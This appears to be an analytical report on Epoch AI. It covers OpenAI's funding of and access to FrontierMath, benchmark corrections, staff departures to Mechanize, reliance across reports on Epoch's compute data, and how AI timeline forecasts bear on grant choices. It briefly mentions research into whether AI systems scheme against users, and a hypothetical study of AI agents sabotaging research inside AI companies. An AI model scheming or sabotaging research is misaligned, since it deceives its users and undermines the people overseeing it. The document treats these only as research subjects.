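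OpenAI probably paid for the audit behind the new version, since Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 contracts with the company. It is reasonable for the owner of a faulty benchmark to pay for repairs, but OpenAI's models also compete on this one, and a choice about which answers to accept could affect their ranking.

Outsiders can't settle this by asking who gained from the changes. Only versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gained credit from the two Tier 4 corrections in January, but that could be expected even if the corrections were fair. OpenAI's models held the top scores, so they were the most likely to have solved a difficult problem that Epoch had marked incorrectly. The stable rankings after the June audit are mildly reassuring. A review of the changes by mathematicians with no connection to OpenAI would be a better check, but Epoch would need OpenAI's permission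 to show them the problems.

OpenAI's ownership may also have made the errors last longer. In the 19 months between FrontierMath's launch and the new version, almost nobody outside Epoch and OpenAI could read the problems and report mistakes. Any private benchmark has this weakness to some extent, but a measurer that owns the problems can decide for itself to bring in reviewers.

### GPT-6 Astra's score

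In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" it. Vellum's copy of the announcement's results table gives the score as 97.6%. The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so Astra solved 40 of them.

On its page for the corrected set, Epoch says that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset" of FrontierMath and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement. The older terms still allow a rough calculation of how many withheld problems Astra solved. Epoch originally withheld 20 Tier 4 problems and later removed seven private ones. Even if all seven came from the withheld group, 13 would remain. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it must have solved at least 12 of those 13.

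OpenAI's access therefore can't explain the score, provided that the audit didn't give the company access to the withheld problems. Anthropic doesn't have OpenAI's access to the solutions, yet its Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 of the 41 problems (87.8%) and its Claude Opus 5 solved 30 (73.2%). If Anthropic's model can solve nearly 90% of the problems without inside information, it isn't surprising that OpenAI's can solve a few more.

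Rival developers still have some access to the problems, however. When Epoch tests a model through its developer's own service, the text of each problem passes through that developer's computers. Epoch seems to take this risk seriously, since it tested a DeepSeek model through another hosting company for data security. A developer that collected problems this way would have to work out the answers itself.

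The jump from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to Astra's 97.6% also overstates the progress between them, because Epoch had corrected the problems in the meantime. Models have clearly improved a great deal, but on a chart joining the two scores, part of the rise would come from Epoch's corrections rather than from better mathematical ability.

By late 2026, Tier 4 was no longer useful for measuring the best models, mainly because they could solve it. OpenAI's access had made people trust its scores less, and the errors had kept many scores too low. There is no good evidence that the access produced a false record.

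### Epoch's new rules and its later contracts

In its January 2025 statement, Epoch promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish this information without being asked. In June 2025 Sevilla added that Epoch would keep ownership of its future benchmarks and give AI companies equitable access to them. It could do this by publishing a benchmark or by selling access to any company that wanted it.

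Tier 4 was the first large project released after these promises. It met the disclosure rule, because Epoch had announced in January that OpenAI was paying for harder problems. It didn't provide equal access, because Epoch gave 28 of the problems and their solutions only to OpenAI. This didn't break the promise, since Sevilla had limited the commitment to "future benchmarks" and mentioned Tier 4 as an existing exception. Still, much of the attention FrontierMath received over the following year went to Tier 4, which fell short of the standard Epoch had just set.

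Epoch handled its evaluation of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 much better. It disclosed alongside the result that xAI had paid for the test and supplied computing credits, that Epoch had signed no confidentiality agreement, and that Epoch would publish the score whatever it was. Grok 4 solved 2% of the Tier 4 problems. Eight of the 48 attempts ran into technical errors, most of which Epoch would have counted as failures, so the score may slightly understate the model's ability. Publishing a paying client's poor result is some of the best available evidence that Epoch is editorially independent, though xAI had less to lose because almost every model was failing the test.

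By the time of GPT-5.4, Epoch was also testing OpenAI models before their release, despite its earlier worry about confidentiality agreements. It still published GPT-5.4 Pro's results, including the comparison between visible and withheld problems. Early access also makes an evaluator dependent on the company, which can withdraw that access if it dislikes the evaluator's reports.

Two newer benchmarks avoid some of the trouble by using unsolved problems, which have no answer key for a sponsor to see. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that the Open Problems benchmark includes only questions that have resisted serious attempts and whose solutions a computer can check. Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot.

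But OpenAI is a client here too, as Epoch's 2026 contracts include a "FrontierMath: Open Problems Verifier" for the company. A verifier is a program that checks whether a proposed solution works, and it can be nearly as useful as an answer key. A developer can use one to check thousands of its model's attempts immediately, or to reward the model for successful attempts during training. Epoch's rule allows it to sell such a tool if other companies can buy it too. The list of contracts doesn't include the terms, but Epoch could publish them to show whether other companies can buy this one.

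The other new benchmark offers fewer opportunities for special access. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 open problems chosen from a public website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically. Every system gets the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem, so a full run costs at most $20,400. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, scored 3%, or about two problems.

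A benchmark of unsolved problems has the disadvantage that nobody knows how hard the problems are. Some may need only a clever search, while others may be out of reach for decades, so it is hard to predict from a low score when the next one will be solved. Benchmarks with known answers are still useful for measuring steady improvement, and they are the ones that need protection from their sponsors.

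### The departure to Mechanize

Besiroglu, who had responded for Epoch in the FrontierMath dispute, announced three months later that he was leaving to lead Mechanize. The start-up planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to help AI systems learn to do people's jobs. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Mechanize described its potential market as the total pay of the world's workers, around $60 trillion a year. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both Epoch researchers, joined Besiroglu. Sevilla later wrote that three employees had left with him.

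The reaction was hostile, especially among people who worry about AI risk. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic wrote that the news seemed to confirm that Epoch's research had been "directly feeding into frontier capability work".

More careful critics argued that donors had funded Epoch to understand AI and make it safer, and that this money had given the founders of Mechanize several years to gain skills, a reputation and a detailed knowledge of AI trends. They said the founders were now using these to speed up the technology that many of the donors feared. The critics also argued that the departures would make AI safety groups more reluctant to share information with colleagues who held different opinions, since any of them might leave to start a company.

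Barnett replied that he had never taken money intended for slowing AI down and used it to speed AI up. He said Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and had no plans to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. He also rejected the idea that a past employer's donors could have a permanent claim on his career. Some critics found the word "meaningful" too vague, but none produced evidence that Mechanize had taken anything from Epoch.

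Sevilla replied that Epoch had never required its staff to agree about AI. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left earlier to start Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies, among other things, whether AI systems scheme against the people who use them. Sevilla considers it natural for employees with different beliefs to work together for a time and then part ways. He said he had helped to start Epoch partly to learn more about AI risk, and had become more sceptical of that risk as he did.

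The charge that Mechanize misused donations is weak. Most of Epoch's grants were for general support, and its main donor, Coefficient Giving, has since given it much more money, which it would be unlikely to do if it felt cheated. Epoch published the research that donors had paid for, so anyone could use it, including people building AI.

A more convincing, narrower complaint is that people who measure AI trends may favour an industry they hope to join. Many governments restrict what officials can do immediately after leaving office because of the same concern. It applies whether automation is good or bad. An employee who planned to found a safety organisation could have the same kind of conflict if it would need grants from people alarmed by Epoch's figures.

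### What a departure shows about the data

A researcher's next job is poor evidence about the accuracy of an estimate they have already published. Most later estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than the estimate of about 3× a year that Besiroglu co-wrote, although someone planning to sell automation might prefer a high number. One of the higher estimates is by Scher of MIRI, which wants to stop the race that Mechanize joined. The strongest criticism of the 3× estimate concerns an assumption in its statistical model, which other researchers could examine because the paper described it.

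Outsiders can likewise redo many of Epoch's estimates of training compute after their authors have left. Judgements that leave no public trace are more vulnerable. An employee with private plans could influence which subjects are measured, which draft findings are dropped and which benchmarks are built, without changing a published figure.

The two organisations' work overlapped somewhat. By June 2025 Epoch had run pilots for benchmarks in software engineering and remote work, and Mechanize was setting out to build benchmarks and training environments for office jobs. Software and remote work are obvious things to measure for any organisation interested in AI's effect on the economy, so the overlap doesn't show that anyone at Epoch chose the pilots to prepare for a business. But outsiders can't tell when Besiroglu and his colleagues began planning Mechanize, or which decisions they took part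 in after that. According to Dyos, Besiroglu and Erdil intended to stay at Epoch for about a month after the announcement.

Of Epoch's co-founders, Hobbhahn left to make AI safer and Besiroglu left to make it automate work faster, so Epoch's staff can't all have agreed about what to do. But they may both have expected AI to become extremely powerful, and nobody is known to have left Epoch because they thought AI would be unimportant.

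### Safeguards for contracts and staff

FrontierMath is a strong argument for naming sponsors before the work begins. Early disclosure would have done Epoch almost no harm if OpenAI had agreed to it, and if OpenAI had refused, Epoch would have learned something useful about its client. Disclosure is much less valuable after the first results, because contributors have already done the work. The announcement should also cover ownership and access, since "supported by OpenAI" could describe anything from a small donation to full control of the answers.

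Epoch's ownership of FrontierMath would have prevented more of the trouble than disclosure alone. Epoch could then have decided which companies received the problems and shown them to outside reviewers, who might have found the errors sooner. The drawback is cost. Epoch approached several possible funders before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, and a company will usually pay less for something it doesn't own. Donors who want independent benchmarks may have to pay for them in full.

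If every developer can study a benchmark's answers, none has a special advantage in the rankings, but all of their scores may be too high. Denying access to everyone is safer for a benchmark with an answer key, while full publication is reasonable for unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check.

A holdout set helps even when the sponsor owns everything else, but it has to be large to detect small differences in scores. With 53 withheld problems and 237 visible ones, a model that solves about half of them would need a gap of roughly 15 percentage points between its scores on the two sets before chance became an unlikely explanation. In Tier 4, with 20 problems withheld and 28 visible, the gap would have to be around 30 points. Even an equal split of the 290 problems would only reduce the detectable gap to about 12 points. Holdouts of this size can expose a model that has memorised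 the answers, but not a company that has gained a few points by tuning its methods to the benchmark.

The Mechanize case supports a modest rule, under which employees could declare when they start planning a company in the same field and then take no part in choosing projects or editing results that might affect it. Epoch could publish the date of the declaration when the employee leaves. A ban on joining AI companies would go too far. It would drive away many of the people who understand the technology best, and those who remained would probably have more similar opinions.

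Sevilla has said that Epoch may negotiate a fair price with employees who want to make money from work they did there. This protects Epoch's property, but it doesn't address the months before a departure, when an employee planning a new business may still be helping to decide what Epoch measures.

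## How many reports rest on the same data

An error in Epoch AI's data can mislead people who have never heard of Epoch. When the same growth rate appears in several reports on where AI is heading by governments, think tanks and AI companies, it often comes from a single database, but the repetition makes it look well established.

### Following the figures back

The table traces claims in six documents from 2026 to the people who collected the data. Three of the documents are Stanford's AI Index; the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers; and Sarma and colleagues' RAND review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities at most kinds of work. The other three are the Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues; *AI Sovereignty*, a paper on AI and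 national power; and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues.

| Subject | Document | Claim | Who collected the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Compute for the largest models grew about 5× a year | Epoch AI |
| | AI Index | Training compute of notable models kept rising | Epoch AI |
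| | Sarma and colleagues | Compute for frontier models grew 4–6× a year from 2010 | Epoch AI |
| | Genewein and colleagues | Compute for the largest training runs grew about 4× a year over a decade | Epoch AI |
| | *AI Sovereignty* | Highest, lowest and average training compute of notable models | Epoch AI |
| Capability | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Task length at 80% success doubled about every seven months | METR |
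| | Sarma and colleagues | Task length at 50% success doubled about every seven months | METR |
| | Genewein and colleagues | AI can do more and more cognitive tasks once reserved for people | METR and three other papers |
| Expert opinion | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 50% chance that AI scores 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute |
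| | Sarma and colleagues | 50% chance by 2047 that machines outperform people at every task | AI Impacts |
| | Karger and colleagues | Economists give a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | The authors, in a new survey |

All five claims about compute rest on Epoch's data. Six prominent documents can't show what share of all AI reports use that data, but reliance on Epoch is probably common because few other organisations estimate training compute. The claims about expert opinion come from more varied sources, although Coefficient Giving has funded all of those sources.

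The compute growth rates of 4×, 5× and 4–6× are not independent estimates, because they come from different versions of one database, though they cover different periods. A single rate can also produce forecasts that seem to conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two figures for how much the compute of the largest models could grow by 2030: 125-fold in a summary and roughly 3,000-fold in the main text. Both match growth of 5× a year, the first over three years (5^3 = 125) and the second over five (5^5 = 3,125).

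*AI Sovereignty* also gives a lower rate, 2.4–3.0× a year since 2016, using hardware purchases as a proxy for training compute. This could still be consistent with the other rates, because chips keep improving and a developer that buys three times as much hardware can do more than three times as many calculations.

Some of the dependence is harder to see. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted scores on FrontierMath, which Epoch built, so their forecast depended on Epoch's answer key as well as their own judgement. The forecast was almost certainly too cautious, because GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the hardest tier and the experts were predicting scores on much easier problems. They probably underestimated AI progress, but some faulty problems in the benchmark may also have made models look weaker than they were. The forecast reached governments through the international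 report before Epoch corrected those problems.

People with ties to Epoch also worked on the international report. Its writing group included Anson Ho of Epoch; Tom Davidson, who advised Epoch at its launch; and Girish Sastry, one of Epoch's donors. Sevilla, Epoch's director, was an informal reviewer. However, the senior advisers included Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to answer AI Impacts' survey, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a "normal technology". Reviewers with such different views can catch a misleading interpretation. But most can't tell whether Epoch's estimate for a secret training run is right, and those who work at AI companies may not be free to correct it.

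### When "independent" methods agree

Sarma and colleagues at RAND find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute trends have all moved towards an earlier date for AGI. They argue that agreement across "independent methods" strengthens the evidence. The methods do differ, but the people using them can read one another's work, and Coefficient Giving has supported work on two of the three. It helped pay for AI Impacts' expert survey and published Davidson's model of how fast AI could improve, and Ajeya Cotra developed the most influential compute model for it. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

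Their review also rates the compute trend as highly robust and explains that its ratings reflect each signal's "consistency and independence". The evidence cited for this trend is two papers led by Sevilla, which are consistent but not independent, because one extends the other's data. The review also calls a European assessment of AGI independent, while noting that it covered the same evidence. RAND published that assessment as well, and two of its authors contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

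Language models may now be adding to the repetition. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the RAND review's text, which the researchers checked and revised. These models learn from much of the same public writing, so they are likely to repeat widely quoted figures. Sarma and colleagues noticed no systematic bias from using them but kept in mind that the models might share blind spots.

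### What five agreeing reports are worth

Suppose n sources estimate the same quantity, all equally accurately, and the errors of any two have correlation r. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, the sources are always wrong together. When a single estimate has variance σ² (its average squared error, if it isn't biased), the average of all n estimates has variance:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

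The average of k unrelated estimates would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Assumed correlation, r | Five sources count as | Twenty sources count as | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These values of r are assumptions. If r is 0.8, five reports provide as much information as about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more reports with the same r could never raise that figure above 1.25. Adding one equally accurate estimate with unrelated errors to the five would raise it to about 2.2.

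Epoch estimates that compute grows 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Averaging five independent estimates of the same quality would narrow the interval to about 4.6× to 5.4×. If the errors in the five estimates had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would be about 4.3× to 5.7×, and at 0.8 it would be about 4.1× to 5.9×.

The right value of r depends on the kind of error. It may be fairly low for mistakes in Epoch's calculations, since someone who fits a new trend line to Epoch's data could discover them. If Epoch has underestimated the compute behind GPT-4.5, or if its database is missing the largest training runs, the error affects everyone who uses the data and r is close to 1. A report that only quotes Epoch's growth rate adds no evidence for it, however many experts signed the report.

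### Compute thresholds in law

A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, and the EU's AI Act both set thresholds in training compute. Epoch AI is a leading source of compute figures and works for governments, but its list of clients doesn't show that its data determined these thresholds. Epoch dates its consultations for the EU AI Office to 2026, about two years after the EU adopted the Act. Its data may have had some influence, since the list may omit small contracts and officials can use published data without hiring anyone, but that possibility doesn't justify crediting Epoch with the thresholds.

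Epoch's data has a clearer use once a threshold exists, because outsiders need estimates to work out which models exceed it. If the same estimates are used to set the threshold and to apply it, their errors can cancel out. Suppose legislators want a rule to cover only the five largest models, and they choose the threshold from estimates that are all half the true values. If the regulator uses those estimates too, the rule covers the intended five. If it uses the developers' own records, every figure doubles and the rule may cover models that the legislators meant to leave out. The regulator should still prefer the developers' records, which are more accurate, but should then check whether the threshold needs to change as well.

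### When the funder uses the figures

Coefficient Giving funds Epoch and relies on its work. Muehlhauser's remark about the timelines analysis shows that the funder uses Epoch's figures in its planning, but not that its formal strategy cites them.

Paying for a measurement and then acting on it isn't circular, because the amount of compute that OpenAI used for a model doesn't depend on what Coefficient believes.

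Coefficient's reasoning would be circular if it treated agreement among projects it funds as independent support for its own views. If Epoch's data, AI Impacts' survey and Cotra's model all suggest that AI will soon transform the world, part of the agreement may come from how Coefficient chose what to fund.

The Chicago working paper, which Coefficient also funded, is some evidence against a simple version of this worry, that the funder wants every study to predict an economic revolution. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial AI progress by 2030 but US economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-term forecasts. Even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected growth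 of only 3.5%.

If policymakers discuss compute mainly because a funder paid for figures on it, their interest doesn't show that the funder was right to think compute important, even if the figures are accurate.

Forecasts can also help produce the trend they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry planned around it, and Gordon Moore called such a trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". AI companies that plan their spending around a published growth rate could have the same effect. Later measurements would correctly show that the trend had continued, but not that it would have continued if nobody had published it.

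### One shared dataset or several

A shared dataset makes results comparable. Before Epoch had a large database, estimates of the doubling time of training compute varied widely, partly because researchers used small, separate samples. Two analysts who start from the same records can find the model or assumption that explains their disagreement.

Shared records also make errors easier to find and fix. Scher's estimate of catch-up progress fell sharply after he corrected the records of a few models, and anyone else who used those records could benefit from the corrections. But corrections spread slowly when people copy a number without going back to its source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out a month before METR corrected its recent time horizons, so readers who take METR's figures from the report get the uncorrected ones.

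Duplication is also expensive, because a rival that copied Epoch's whole operation would spend much of its money reading the same public documents. For AI capabilities, the international report describes a shortage of shared data. It states that no comprehensive and continuously updated account exists, which leaves policymakers to piece one together from many benchmarks and sources.

The strongest reason to have competing datasets is that users of a single one can't see all its flaws. They may not notice that it omits a kind of model until they compare it with another list. A competing dataset would also show how much Epoch's rules for including models affect the trend, and it could continue even if Epoch lost its main donor.

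Sarma and colleagues note that in weather forecasting and economics, competing national agencies and research teams have spent decades refining separate models. By contrast, single teams or individuals built most of the influential AI timeline models, and independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce them. The RAND paper recommends expanding Epoch's tracking and bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to challenge assumptions that current forecasters share.

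AI measurers could get most of both benefits by agreeing on definitions but collecting data separately. National statisticians calculate the size of an economy from spending, from incomes and from output. The three totals should be equal, so any gap reveals an error. Similarly, one group could estimate training compute from published details of models while another used chip sales, electricity use and company accounts. The second group could begin with the 20 largest models, because the frontier trend depends on a few very large training runs.

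### What counts as a second source

The easiest check is to reanalyse an existing table. *AI Sovereignty*, for example, calculated its own summary figures for compute, training time and dataset size from Epoch's records. It also counted the models behind each figure, because many records are incomplete. Reanalysis can reveal a calculation error or show that a trend depends on its starting year, but it can't show that Epoch's estimate for a model is wrong.

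A different method provides stronger support if it also uses different inputs. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind use growth rates of 1.5× a year for computing power per dollar and 2.5× for investment in hardware. Multiplied together, these give 3.75×, close to the 4× growth in compute for the largest training runs. The hardware rate comes from Max Roser, the founder of the data publisher Our World in Data, and his colleagues. But Genewein and colleagues also cite Epoch for trends in hardware and investment, so this is only partly an independent check. The 3.75× figure is also for the world's total computing capacity, which doesn't have to grow at the same rate as the compute used in individual training runs.

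New raw data is usually the most valuable, but a new survey can repeat the framing choices of an old one. The paper by Karger and colleagues has a central bank's name on its cover, but the views are the authors' own, and seven of the fifteen work at the Forecasting Research Institute. The paper's slow scenario for 2030 closely resembles the one in LEAP, the institute's survey of AI experts, and both include freelance software jobs and a dishwasher. If LEAP's scenario assumes too much progress, as its critic argued, so does the paper's.

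AI progress continues in all three of the Chicago survey's scenarios. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed four scenarios for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, including one in which progress stalls. Respondents to the Chicago survey who expected a stall would have had to choose "slow", so its results can't show how many of them think AI has nearly reached its limits.

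In the Chicago survey, Karger and colleagues improved on LEAP by asking people directly how likely each scenario was, which avoids LEAP's confusion between a probability and a predicted share of votes. They also surveyed economists and the public, so the study is a useful second source on what people expect, even though it shares staff, a funder and some wording with LEAP.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about the long-run economy was about what highly capable AI would do to it, rather than how soon such AI would arrive. This suggests that records of how companies use AI, and of what then happens to their output and staff, would be more useful than a second database of training compute, which wouldn't settle that disagreement.

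## Whether a trend figure changes a research priority

A trend figure matters to a funder only if a different figure would have led to a different grant. An analyst takes a measure such as METR's time horizon, fits a growth rate, decides what level would count as advanced AI and works out when AI would reach it. The funder then asks which projects would finish before that date. An error at any step can change the grant, but often it changes only the date.

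### Two projects and a deadline

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. Project A studies a specific intervention and yields 1 unit of benefit after one year. Project B is a broad risk assessment and yields 3 units after six years. Each project's benefit counts only if it comes before advanced AI.

Let m be the median wait for advanced AI in years. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the chance that it hasn't arrived by year t is 2^(−t/m). With a median of three years, for example, the chance is a half after three years and a quarter after six. The projects' expected values are:

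A = 1 × 2^(−1/m)

B = 3 × 2^(−6/m)

A is better when 2^(−1/m) is greater than 3 × 2^(−6/m). Multiplying both sides by 2^(6/m) gives 2^(5/m) > 3. Taking base-2 logarithms gives 5/m > 1.585, so A is better when m is below about 3.2 years.

For a funder choosing in December 2026, the break-even date is early 2030. Any later median favours B, so someone who expects advanced AI in 2040 and someone who expects it in 2060 should make the same grant, even if they disagree about the trend data.

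### Current forecasts and the events they name

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder exists once a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

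The group changed its forecasts again on 10 November, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

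The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) predicts a much later date, but for a more demanding event. The report's definition of AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among the skilled forecasters the institute calls superforecasters.

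The table puts these medians into the formula, counting each wait from the date of the forecast.

| Forecast | Event | Median wait | Value of A | Value of B | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | 2.2 years | 0.73 | 0.45 | A |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | 4.2 years | 0.85 | 1.11 | B |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About 1 year | 0.50 | 0.05 | A |
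| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 24 years | 0.97 | 2.52 | B |

In April, two members of the same small group would have chosen different projects. By November, both would have chosen project A, while the institute's experts would still have preferred project B by a wide margin.

These forecasts describe different events, so they disagree less about speed than their dates suggest. Which event ends a project's usefulness is a framing choice, and it can reverse the grant decision without any change in the data. If B assesses whether AI agents could sabotage research inside AI companies, its findings are needed before those companies hand their research to AI, so the arrival of the superhuman researcher is a sensible deadline. If B assesses what happens when AI can replace office workers, the arrival of AGI, as the institute defines it, is a better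 deadline.

*Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, lists other events that people may mean by "timelines", including AI's first effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point is probably the most relevant deadline for an assessment meant to inform new laws, but the table has no forecast for it.

Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he objects to treating them as evidence that superintelligence is near. The findings concern the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from automated AI research to superintelligence, because AI may need data from other fields that it can't gather by doing AI research. METR's report has no evidence on that step.

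His objection can reverse the example's result. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives exactly one year from now, just as A finishes, but the projects lose their value only when AI surpasses experts in every field. B then has to keep its value for five more years. If the median time between those two AI milestones is L years, B is worth 3 × 2^(−5/L) and A is worth 1, so B wins when L is more than 3.2 years. The break-even wait is the same as before, but it now applies entirely to a step METR didn't study.

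### Changing the payoffs and the curve

If B is worth R times as much as A, the break-even wait is 5 / log₂ R years. The table compares the four forecasts at different values of R.

| Payoff of B | Break-even wait | Kokotajlo, April (2.2 years) | Lifland, April (4.2 years) | November update (1 year) | Institute's experts (24 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 8.5 years | A | A | A | B |
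| 2 units | 5.0 years | A | A | A | B |
| 3 units | 3.2 years | A | B | A | B |
| 10 units | 1.5 years | B | B | A | B |
| 40 units | 0.9 years | B | B | B | B |

B is the better choice if its payoff exceeds 32 units under a one-year median, or about 1.16 units under a 24-year median. The two forecasts lead to different grants only when B's payoff is between those values.

The formula also assumes that the yearly chance of arrival never changes, but it might rise as AI speeds up its own development. One way to represent this is to replace t/m with (t/m)², which raises the break-even median from 3.2 to 4.7 years. Lifland's April median of 4.2 years would then favour A instead of B. If everyone knew the exact date of arrival, A would be the better choice whenever that date fell between years one and six.

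Uncertainty about which kind of world we live in has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the median wait is one year and a 40% chance that it is 24 years. B is then worth more than A (1.04 against 0.69), because almost all of B's value comes from the slower world. But the overall median is about 2.3 years, so a funder who knew only that figure would wrongly choose A.

The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though Lifland and colleagues urge companies and governments to bring one about. Relaxing that assumption can reverse the choice in the same way. Even if the median without a slowdown is one year, B becomes the better project when there is more than about a 19% chance of a slowdown that holds off advanced AI until B is finished. The same threshold applies to the share of each project's value that would survive the arrival of advanced AI, for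 instance because people or AI systems could still use the findings.

For the institute's experts, the curve hardly matters. They put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039, given that it comes before 2100, which is about 20% overall. B would finish in 2032, so it has at least an 80% chance of finishing in time and is worth at least 2.4 units. A can't be worth more than 1. (Multiplying one median answer by another is only approximate, but the margin is large.)

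Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He warns against plans that need more time than that and against plans that fail if the crucial events come later. A funder with many grants can follow this advice by funding both kinds of project. The example allows only one choice, so it applies most to a researcher deciding how to spend the next few years.

### How large an error would change the choice

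Most disputes about trend data move a forecast by a year or two. METR's trend line projects that the best models will reach month-long tasks between January 2027 and February 2028, depending on where the line starts. Errors of this size could change the choice between A and B for someone whose median forecast for advanced AI is roughly between 2028 and 2032. They are unlikely to matter to someone who expects it next year or in 2050.

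The most serious recent challenge to METR's trend comes from data on real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI to be much less capable. He says OpenAI's internal task horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the scenario *AI 2027* would predict.

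OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides figures for a rough check. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The calculation is crude, because each month has only two data points and the 80% values are far outside the measured range. It suggests that Naam is right about reliability, but that the 50% horizon on real work may be growing almost as fast as METR's.

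The level is much lower, however. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which is more than five times OpenAI's October value on this calculation. At five months per doubling, AI would reach 12 hours on real work in about October 2027, 20 months after Opus 4.6 did so on METR's tasks. Adding 20 months to the forecasts would move Kokotajlo's April median past the break-even point, but the November forecasters would still choose A.

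Predicting when an event will happen from a measurement can introduce a larger error than the measurement itself. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. If one forecaster requires a working month and another a working decade, their requirements differ about 120-fold, or about seven doublings. The second forecaster's predicted date would then be about 2.3 years later than the first's if the horizon doubles every four months, and about four years later if it doubles every seven months.

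Partly for this reason, the group now prefers to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It estimates how quickly the gain above normal speed doubles. For example, going from 1.5 to 2 times normal speed doubles the gain from 0.5 to 1. An analyst no longer has to choose a time horizon, but still has to decide how much uplift corresponds to an automated coder.

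The METR report shows how one figure can change one person's choice and leave a colleague's unchanged. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and his colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, close to 2^0.8. Under even their most aggressive model in August, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%.

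Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030, almost exactly the break-even date, so the report moved him from being nearly indifferent to clearly preferring A. Kokotajlo had already put a 50% chance on one arriving before 2029, so he would have chosen A even without the report.

Someone in Lifland's position therefore has good reason to care about the quality of METR's evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments helped drive the acceleration. If it did, AI's contribution may be smaller than METR guessed.

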